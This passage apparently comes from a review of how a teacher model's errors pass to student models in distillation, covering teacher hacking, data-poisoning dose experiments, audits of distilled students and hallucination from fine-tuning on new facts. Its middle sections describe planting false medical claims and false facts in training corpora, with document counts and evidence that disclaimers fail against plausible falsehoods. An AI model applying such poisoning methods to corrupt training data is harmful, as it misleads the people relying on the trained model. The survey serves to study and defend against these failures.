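Repeated training on the same text caused the effect; the teacher's flaws alone were not enough. When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every batch, the student kept getting closer to both the teacher and the oracle. These runs differed from the ones that showed the effect only in the source of the summaries. Training for only one to three epochs also avoided the effect.

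More varied data also helped. One test kept the number of summaries constant but used fewer articles, with two or five summaries of each. The student moved further from the oracle, although its training loss and its distance from the teacher barely changed. Keeping all the articles and adding more summaries of each brought the student closer to the oracle. When the student wrote new summaries for 10% of the batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the effect disappeared.

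Some settings did not follow the pattern. Using fewer prompts made almost no difference in translation, possibly because the sentences were already short and similar. When the largest teacher trained the smallest student, the student's distance from the teacher also rose slightly, which suggests ordinary overfitting.

Tiapkin and colleagues propose a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With new summaries in each batch, the student's distance from the teacher shrank along a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With a fixed set of summaries, the distance departed from that line when teacher hacking set in, and a developer could watch for the same departure.

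This evidence about inherited errors is indirect. The distances depend on wording as well as facts, so a correct summary in different words can count as a deviation. The oracle can also be wrong about the world. New text in every batch does not correct a date that the teacher always gets wrong.

### What agreement with the teacher can hide

Having the student write new text does not always prevent the problem either. In *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the share of the student's solutions that got stuck repeating the same words rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during on-policy distillation on mathematics problems.

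The teacher's probabilities barely penalized this, because after many repetitions of a phrase, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher the start of such a loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. Training was meant to reduce the divergence between student and teacher, and sixteen repetitions reduced it by a factor of 63, so these useless solutions scored as almost perfect.

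Tiapkin and colleagues used short tasks, older models and a different training loss, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it limits how far their remedy generalises. Repetition is not a factual error, but a false date early in a biography written by the student could skew the teacher's predictions in a similar way.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, show mathematically why a constant flaw in the teacher is hard to detect. In their model, the truth depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. The student is a simple neural network that learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs. Let t₀ be the true output, t the teacher's and s the student's, and let E be half the average squared difference between two of them. Then

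$$E_{t_0s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\big]$$

The left side is the student's true error minus its imitation error. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's.

Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor raises the student's true error but does not change the course of training or the imitation error. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because nothing in the student's training data depends on the missing factor. A larger student barely narrows the gap. Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher's faults were random and a well-tuned student could end up closer to the truth than its teacher.

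The proof concerns small networks with numerical inputs, but the reasoning also applies to a fact that the teacher always gets wrong. If a teacher always gives 1908 as Oldenkott's birth year, a student that has learned this date will match the teacher perfectly on it. The warning sign that Tiapkin and colleagues propose would not reveal the error, because it detects a change in how the student approaches the teacher. To find the error, a developer would have to compare the date with a source other than the teacher, such as the obituary.

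## Experiments on how many false documents change a model's answers

A teacher's wrong date for Marta Oldenkott's birth might appear in one training document or in thousands. Researchers have studied how much false text it takes to change a model's answers, mostly by planting falsehoods in the training data. They measure the amount, or dose, as a share of the whole corpus, as a number of documents, or as a ratio to the true text on the same fact. The same dose can be tiny by one of these measures and very large by another.

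### What "a small fraction" leaves out

Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents includes 11 that give Oldenkott's correct birth year, 1911. A teacher adds 100 biographies that say 1908. These make up 0.001% of the corpus but 90% of the documents that give her birth year. Adding 100 documents that name Marseille as the capital of France would also make up 0.001% of the corpus, but if 100,000 documents name Paris, the false ones would be 0.1% of the documents that name the capital.

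Let N be the number of documents in a corpus, F the number that state a falsehood and T the number that state the truth about the same fact. The false share of the corpus, s, and the false part of the text on that fact, r, are

$$s = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{F}{F+T} = \frac{sN}{sN+T}$$

A fixed share therefore means more false documents in a larger corpus. At 0.001%, a corpus of 10 million documents contains 100 false ones, and a corpus of a billion contains 10,000. If the larger corpus contains no more true documents about Oldenkott than the smaller one, the false share of the text about her rises from 90% to 99.9%.

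If a student model gives each answer about as often as it appears in the training data, the ratio of false to true documents determines which answer it gives most often. The number of false documents also matters, because a model usually has to see a claim repeatedly, preferably in several wordings, before it can use it. Their share of all the training data doesn't by itself determine which answer is most common or whether the model can use the claim. For attacks that plant a hidden trigger phrase, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but no true text competes with a secret phrase.

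### Medical falsehoods at 0.001% of a corpus

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, inserted them into copies of the Pile, a large public training corpus, and trained models on the result. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields. The resulting models made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

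When the researchers lowered the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure includes errors that a model trained on the original corpus would also make, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports a significant increase in the risk of medical harm at this level.

The dose looks less negligible by the other two measures. The Pile had over 14 million references to the 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its roughly 210 million documents. If false documents were of average length, 0.001% of the corpus would be about 2,100 of them. If they all concerned one topic of average size, they would make up a little over 1% of the text on it. Their share of the text on a single claim could be far higher. NYU Langone gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's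 skull without anaesthesia. Surgeons have little reason to write that this is dangerous, so few true documents would directly contradict the study.

The team also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, based on the model's 2 trillion training tokens. Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents to implant a single false fact in a model of the same size.

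Five standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The corrupted models scored about as well as the controls, presumably because few of the questions concerned the planted claims. Neither changing the prompts nor further instruction training solved the problem. The team had more success with a screen that compares medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations between medical terms. In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of the malicious content, but that figure doesn't count true statements it would wrongly flag. This method checks a model's answers, whereas other remedies screen claims before training.

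### True and false text in competition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied the ratio of false to true text. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text about 52 well-established facts, in styles ranging from news to forum posts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as 1918 and 1922 for the end of the First World War. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text. Because the corpus contained only text about these facts, changing the ratio also changed the false text's share of the whole corpus, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

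When 10% of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to more than 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% up, but the detailed results show this only from 90%.) Typically, 25–35% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. If 30% of answers are ambiguous, an even split of the rest would be 35% false and 35% correct. With equal amounts of true and false text, the share of false answers was only slightly below that, which suggests that the models' earlier knowledge gave the truth only a small advantage.

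Churina and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the true and false answers during training. Preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then switched quickly. When the training text was all false, they shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of this abruptness may come from the measure, which records only which answer is more probable, so a gradual change appears as a sudden switch when the two probabilities cross.

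The models' answers shifted most on concrete, frequently mentioned facts and stayed comparatively stable on specialised or time-specific ones, contrary to the intuition that common knowledge is the hardest to overwrite. The training also lowered the models' scores on commonsense reasoning. The false answers carried over only partly to other languages.

### How many documents, and how plausible a claim

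Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents per false fact, using 40,000 in their main runs. Models typically began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in the most implausible claims kept rising as more documents were added.

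Repeating documents could partly replace adding new ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, a much smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a larger set for plausible claims. For one blatant falsehood, however, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

Some kinds of fact may need fewer documents than these counts suggest, because most of the planted claims contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas a student may know nothing about Oldenkott. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four groups by plausibility. The most plausible claims described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. The other groups, in decreasing order of plausibility, were false versions of earlier events, subtle technical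 errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and blatant falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse-cube law). On most tests, the probability that the model assigned to a false claim before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claim. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted this less well.

After training, the false claims were hard to remove from the models' answers. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles helped only slightly. Qwen3-32B affirmed the claims about as often when it first wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning as when it answered directly, and it rarely changed its position while reasoning. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the answers of larger models reflected the claims at least as strongly as those of smaller models.

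### Disclaimers in the training text

Labelling the documents as false weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. This was true both when every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and when the notice also pointed out which statements were false. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not.

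The student may believe the claim despite the notice because the training loss rewards it for predicting the false words, whatever notice comes before them. The researchers prevented belief entirely only when they trained the model on chats that instructed it to pretend the claim was true. They suggest that the model then learns the claim as part of a role. Developers should therefore not expect a student to ignore a plausible wrong date just because they added a warning that the teacher-written text may contain errors.

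### Many falsehoods or many repetitions

Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of documents per false claim from 1 to 500 to measure a different effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false claims, with each document's claim in a marked field of the prompt. They then put 80 other false claims in that field and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as the source.

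| Documents per training claim | Acts on a new false claim as its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 32% |

The model never trained on the claims in the test, so this result measures how readily it accepts new falsehoods, not how its acceptance of one falsehood changes with the number of documents supporting it. A single document per claim produced more than half of the total increase. The number of different claims had a larger effect than the number of documents per claim. In another experiment, with 100 documents per claim, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

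A large synthetic corpus also contains many different errors, each repeated only a few times. But no field marks a teacher's errors, and these models had learned to act on whatever the field contained. The result is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary teacher errors make a student more susceptible to false claims.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short statements about countries' capitals. To alter a fact, they added statements that named the wrong city ("The capital of France is Berlin"). Control models got the same number of extra true statements in the same positions.

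For the two smallest models, the researchers altered 11 facts and added 500 or 1,000 false statements about each to the 465 true ones. With 500, the false statements made up 52% of the text on each fact and about 21% of all training tokens, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, they made up 68% of the text on each fact and about 35% of all training tokens, and the models preferred the false capital every time. This is roughly what frequency matching predicts when the false statements go from a bare majority to a clear one. In separate single runs, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B always preferred the false capital after 128 false statements per fact, so 1,000 is not a general threshold.

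Tian and Rizoiu tested decisions with a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the false one from training and six others. A simple program with no geographic information has to pick the country's capital. It asks the trained model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule is fixed, so if it picks a different card on the same board, the model's answers must have changed.

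Each card corresponds to a pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so the program can still find the right card after one wrong answer. It can rank the false capital above the true one only if the model's answers match the false capital on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break favors it.

These are the results with 1,000 false statements per fact:

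| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in game (true → false training) | Games won (true → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
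| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but training on false documents raised the false capital's share of game choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Tian and Rizoiu traced this drop step by step in the smallest model. It preferred the false capital in 100% of direct tests and in 94.5% of choices among eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it sided with the false one only 42.4% of the time. Most of the drop therefore came with the change in the form of the question. The program's error correction can explain much of the rest. If the model sided with the false capital independently on 42.4% of such questions, the chance of its doing so on at least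 three of four would be

$$4 \times 0.424^3 \times 0.576 + 0.424^4 \approx 0.21$$

which is close to the 21.3% in the game. (The calculation ignores ties and the other six cards, so the close match is partly luck.)

The smallest model won little more than half of its games even after training on true documents, so it may have had trouble with the yes-or-no questions. Qwen3.5 9B preferred the false capital in nearly every direct test but still won 96.1% of its games, so it could handle the questions and must still have been able to use the true capital. The direct tests asked models to complete sentences much like those in training, so they may partly have measured how well the models had learned those sentences.

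This helps explain why Slocum and colleagues found that models generally did use false facts in practical tasks. Their documents varied widely, whereas Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the variety of their documents, direct answers hardly changed, but the models relied on the false fact much less in indirect tasks. A teacher that repeats the same error in many kinds of text may therefore affect a student's decisions more than the game results suggest.

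A correct direct answer doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5B model switched from choosing the true capital to choosing the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the 1.5B model. When Tian and Rizoiu compared two models that were both trained on true statements, they found an average of only 3 such switches for the 0.5B model and 1.5 for the 1.5B model. In these cases, the false statements had brought the two capitals' probabilities close together without changing which was higher.

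Some of the extra mistakes didn't resemble the planted claim. Gemma 2's win rate fell by 26.4 points after training on false documents, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may choose a third city, so counting only Berlin answers would miss these errors.

A general benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test, training Qwen3.5 9B on false information about a capital lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, by 4.4 points. Training it on true information lowered the score by 4.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

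### What correction repairs

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the false training in Qwen2.5 1.5B. More training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help. The model began its answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but its effect on decisions depended on the original mixture.

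When the original training had included true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct tests. They won 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before the correction. When false statements had replaced all the true ones, correction again restored nearly all direct answers, but the models won only 10.8% of games, down from more than 80% before the correction and below the 12.5% expected from random picking. Models with no false training won 88.4% after the same extra training. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

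The evidence for the collapse comes from three runs of one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of correction also impaired models that had never trained on the falsehoods, so the extra training itself can do harm. A student model's corpus will often contain some true text on a disputed fact, and in those cases the milder result is the better guide.

### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu's other case used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences and charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires.

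The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. (The model is listed as Qwen2.5 1.5B in the appendix but as Qwen3.5 in the main text.) They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text.

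Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for the exact number would have missed more than half of these cases.

Tian and Rizoiu tested the effects of the number and the wording separately by writing passages that combined either count, 24 or 183, with either charges or arson arrests. Passages about arrests led models to assert arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the count was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Passages about charges never led models to assert arrests, but those with the wrong count led them to repeat 183 in 5 of 12 answers. The models could therefore learn either error without the other. The samples are small, and all concern one event.

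Later in training, models trained on the false posts repeated the posts' exact figure, 183, less often, but decisions based on their replies did not become more accurate. The researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true count, 24, exceeds neither. Between an early and a late point in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133. The posts caused only some of the wrong decisions, since models trained on neutral text also ended with 68, often because they too answered 133.

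### From planted falsehoods to a teacher's mistakes

A teacher's accidental errors differ from planted ones most clearly in consistency. When Slocum and colleagues revised a poor set of documents so that they no longer contradicted the false account, the model's belief in that account rose substantially. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions made no difference. A teacher that gives Oldenkott a different birth year in every biography should therefore do far less damage than the same number of planted documents, while the damage from one that always gives 1908 is much closer to that of planted documents. Consistent errors also did more harm than random ones in Krestnikov's corpora.

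Accidental errors also tend to involve fewer documents. A teacher model would rarely write 10,000 texts about one crystallographer, but fewer may be enough to pass on an error. One run in the bushfire study used only 25 false passages, or 0.44% of the training tokens, and the model still asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers. In the matching run with 100 false passages, the model did so in 5 of 12. Two runs cannot establish how the effect depends on the number of false passages, but they show that a few dozen can be enough for a small model to pick up a false claim during continued pretraining.

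The ratio of false to true documents is higher for obscure subjects. The teacher's text may be almost everything the student is trained on about Oldenkott, and no true account exists of a disease that someone has invented on the web. Accidental errors are also likely to be plausible, because a teacher's mistake is usually a claim to which it assigned a high probability, and a student with similar training data may well do the same. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, plausible claims were the easiest to implant, and disclaimers helped least against them.

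## Audits of students trained on real teachers' output

In the planting experiments, researchers chose the false claims and how often they appeared. In an audit, researchers instead find the mistakes made by a student trained on a real teacher's text, then look for them in that text.

### A study-abroad adviser

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, built a chatbot to advise people who want to study abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, wrote all 2,274 training conversations. A program supplied the questions by filling templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. Some questions made no sense, such as one about a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, which offers no such degree. Gemini answered anyway and invented entry requirements.

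Before training, Hosen ran scripts that checked the conversations' format, length and mix of topics and searched for duplicates. Every conversation had the right format and none was a duplicate, but no script checked whether the answers were true.

Hosen compared the student, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, with the original model on 50 new prompts. A third model, blind to which model wrote each answer, preferred the original model's answer on 23 prompts and the student's on 9. It gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the original model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen then checked the most sensitive of these cases against official sources and found four prompts on which the student had confidently stated something false and the original model had not. The original model declined or hedged on only two of the 50 prompts and the student on one, so avoiding answers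 does not explain the original model's better results.

Meanwhile, the student's answers had become more similar to Gemini's. A developer who measured only that similarity would have concluded that the training had worked, as can also happen in teacher hacking.

Hosen searched the training answers for each of the four errors:

| Topic | Student's error | Related error in the training answers |
|---|---|---|
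| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public scheme, after at least six months | They may be eligible after more than 12 months |
| Medicine at Stanford | Explains how to apply for an undergraduate degree that does not exist | Explains how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, whose degree has a different name |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names scholarships that nobody could confirm exist | Lists Brazil under Commonwealth Scholarships, though it is not a Commonwealth member |
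| Harvard Medical School | Applicants must take the GRE, a general admissions test | Invents requirements for the data science degree |

Only the Medicare claim comes close to an inherited error in the strict sense, and even there the waiting period changed. The other three pairs contain the same type of mistake but different claims. In those, the student seems to have learned to describe any degree or scholarship a user mentions, whether or not it exists.

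Loose matches are also easy to find in a corpus with many errors. When the judging model checked 40 random training answers, 11 (28%) contained a clearly false claim, or 16 (40%) if less certain cases are included. The confidence intervals for these rates range from 16% to 55%. At a 28% error rate, ten random answers would include at least one with an error about 96% of the time, if errors are independent. An error of the same type is harder to find than an error of any type, but much easier to find than the same false claim.

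Hosen checked facts only where the judge had scored the models differently, so the audit would miss mistakes that both models made. Its count of four errors against none therefore does not give the models' error rates. The audit also covers a single training run, and models from the same family judged both the student and the training data.

Hosen proposes a better test, which nobody has run on this student. It would compare questions whose closest training answers are correct with those whose closest training answers are wrong. If the student does worse than the original model only on the second group, the false answers caused the decline, not the fine-tuning itself. Gemini's own answers to the test prompts exist, so an auditor could more easily check whether Gemini made the same four mistakes. Hara and Hino recommend measuring all three gaps, between truth and teacher, teacher and student,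 and truth and student, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether to improve the teacher or enlarge the student.

### Copying in translation models

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) included a control that Hosen lacked, a second student that learned the same task from human text. For five language pairs, Dankers and Raunak trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentences with existing translations. The teacher then translated the same sentences, and a smaller student learned from its translations. A baseline model of the student's size learned from the original translations, so the two differed only in who had translated their training sentences.

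The students translated better than the baselines overall. On average, they reproduced 35.3% of their teachers' translations word for word. They also reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baselines did, in relative terms, although they had seen only the 18.4% of those translations that the teachers repeated exactly.

Some of this copying added content that the input did not contain. Dankers and Raunak cut off the end of each source sentence and checked whether a model still produced the full translation from training. Given only the Polish for "representation of Trinidad and Tobago", one model wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that a model reproduced, such completions were 57% more common in students than in baselines. In 59% of the students' cases, the memorised text was the teacher's version rather than the original. One student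 added a website name from the end of the training sentence, but its teacher did not when given the same shortened sentence.

The students also hallucinated more than the baselines. Translations that got stuck repeating the same two words at least ten times were 31% more common, though this varied widely and Polish to English showed no increase. The teachers produced the fewest of these loops and the baselines were as small as the students, so neither simple copying nor small size can explain the increase. Another failure, giving the same translation for at least five different sentences, was about 14% more common in students than in baselines but most common in teachers.

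The pattern reversed for training sentences whose original translations were poor. On these, the students' translations scored higher on an automatic quality metric than those of both the teachers and the baselines. The students also rarely copied translations to which the teacher had given a low probability. This would follow from the averaging argument if the teacher's low-probability translations were mostly scattered mistakes, but Dankers and Raunak did not test that explanation.

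Changing the teacher helped, so part of the problem lay in the teacher's text. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned each teacher on 500,000 sentences that it already translated confidently, matching the original translations almost exactly. This reduced loops in the students' translations by 59%, while fine-tuning on random sentences increased them by about 10%. All these failures are rare and concern faithfulness to a source sentence, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a student would repeat a false birth date.

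### True facts that the student did not know

As Becker and colleagues found, a student can become readier to invent even when its training text is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already studied this effect in the experiment that Kaplan and colleagues later repeated on newer models. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They counted a fact as unknown if the model had not given the right answer in any of 170 attempts before training. They then varied the share of unknown facts and tested the model on other questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

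$$A = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

A is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them lowers A by about four points. The measured accuracy of a model trained on such a mixture fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% at the end of training.

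The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, and a model trained only on them still got 96% of the questions it had once answered reliably. After 50 passes, it got 56%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set.

Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. But it answered fewer than 60% of all questions, so it gave about 36 correct answers per 100 questions at its best point, compared with 43 for the model that always answered.

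This matters for distillation because a large teacher usually encodes many facts that a small student does not. Training the student on even an accurate biography of Marta Oldenkott may make its statements about other people less reliable.

In a later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught a small model about some of these people, so they knew exactly which facts were new to it. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model already knew. Even a small number of new facts did severe damage if the training set held no familiar examples of the same attribute. With familiar examples mixed in, accuracy declined slowly until new facts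 dominated. The overall share of unfamiliar facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied, therefore doesn't fully predict the damage. A teacher-written set with a few hundred obscure birth dates and no well-known ones might do more harm than its size suggests.

Dang and colleagues link the damage to the model's attention layers. After the model had learned new facts, these layers gave less weight to the person's name and more to the wording around it. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and much of the accuracy. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that facts about random identifiers cause almost no forgetting, since a model could learn to neglect those identifiers too. Both mechanisms may operate, but no one has tested them in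 the same experiment.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested a real teacher's output by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. Accuracy on facts outside the training set ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where the model started, a much smaller loss than with their artificial mixture.

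To reduce the loss, they saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions when their probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 on the Alpaca data, and from about 15 points to about 2 in the artificial mixture. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as before. That is a drawback when the new facts include a teacher's errors, because a student trained this way would keep its old knowledge but also learn the false claim that Oldenkott was born in 1908.

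### Style without knowledge

In 2023, many developers believed they could copy ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several such imitations, mostly on conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

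A test of factual questions gave a different result:

| Training text from ChatGPT | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The students had learned ChatGPT's writing style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best student wrote a tidy list of differences, all of them wrong. ChatGPT's list for the same question was mostly right, so the student had not copied these errors from it.

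The fall from 17% to 10% probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the test accepts only answers that match a reference exactly, and a student that has learned to chat may give the correct name within a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between conversational training and the test. This may also explain some of the gain from short questions, which taught the test's format as well as facts. The more lasting lesson is that raters without specialist knowledge rewarded confident writing and missed the errors.

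### Overconfidence

A student that can pick up an authoritative tone might also pick up a teacher's habit of guessing, as Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They wanted to stop competitors from copying a model. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, they trained teachers to keep solving tasks while writing text to which a small model would assign low probability. Students trained on these teachers' output scored much lower. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one fell from 74% to 26%, although its teacher still scored 84%.

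Zhan and colleagues then read the students' answers to questions the students had answered correctly before distillation. On factual questions, the students often gave fluent but false answers with no sign of doubt. The proposed explanation builds on Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring rules reward guessing. Reinforcement learning would train the teacher to guess confidently, and distillation would pass this habit to the students.

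The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis. It has no comparison with a teacher that had learned to admit ignorance, and the researchers had deliberately made these teachers harmful to learn from. The students had also known the answers beforehand, so their errors were not ordinary guesses about unfamiliar facts. The students also failed on reasoning problems, where they reached the right answer, kept rechecking it and switched to a wrong one. This failure clearly did not come from the teachers' own behaviour, because teachers that continued from the same point in the text kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.

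Zhan and colleagues also tested unmodified teachers, which are more relevant to everyday distillation. They had students write 16 answers to each question and computed the distillation loss for each answer. Depending on the models and the subject, a wrong answer had a lower loss than a right one on 22% to 66% of questions, so training would have favoured the wrong one. The highest figures came from a difficult test of specialist knowledge, where the largest of three Qwen teachers did worst. The loss also depends on the student's own probabilities, so it doesn't purely measure the teacher's preferences. Despite these misleading signals, learning from an ordinary teacher still raised the smallest Qwen student's accuracy on the same test from 13.5% to as much as 19.7%.

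A student can also become overconfident when its teacher is not, because a single sampled answer doesn't show how uncertain the teacher was. Cui and Pei found that small students trained on one answer per question gave less varied answers than their teacher, but in another of their experiments the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

### Learning from probabilities instead of text

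The teacher's full probabilities would show the student that doubt. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether they reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers written by people, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term rewards predicting the next word of the text, the second rewards matching a larger model's probabilities for that word, and α sets the weight of the second. The remedy from Kaplan and colleagues has the same form, with an earlier copy of the student as the teacher. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained each student with the first term alone. They then had the students summarise news articles from two collections and used an automatic checker to score how well the article supported each summary:

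| Student | CNN/Daily Mail, text alone → with teacher | XSum, text alone → with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.3% → 87.7% | 73.8% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 93.8% | 79.2% → 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% → 92.5% | 76.0% → 77.6% |

These results use the largest α for each student. The gains are small, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs. A second measure, which estimates from the model's attention whether a passage is supported, fell in three of the six comparisons. In the example Nguyen and colleagues chose to illustrate the benefit, the student trained without a teacher was given an article about a rugby player's transfer but wrote a history of the club. The student trained with a teacher summarised the article but added that the contract was for two years, which is not in the article.

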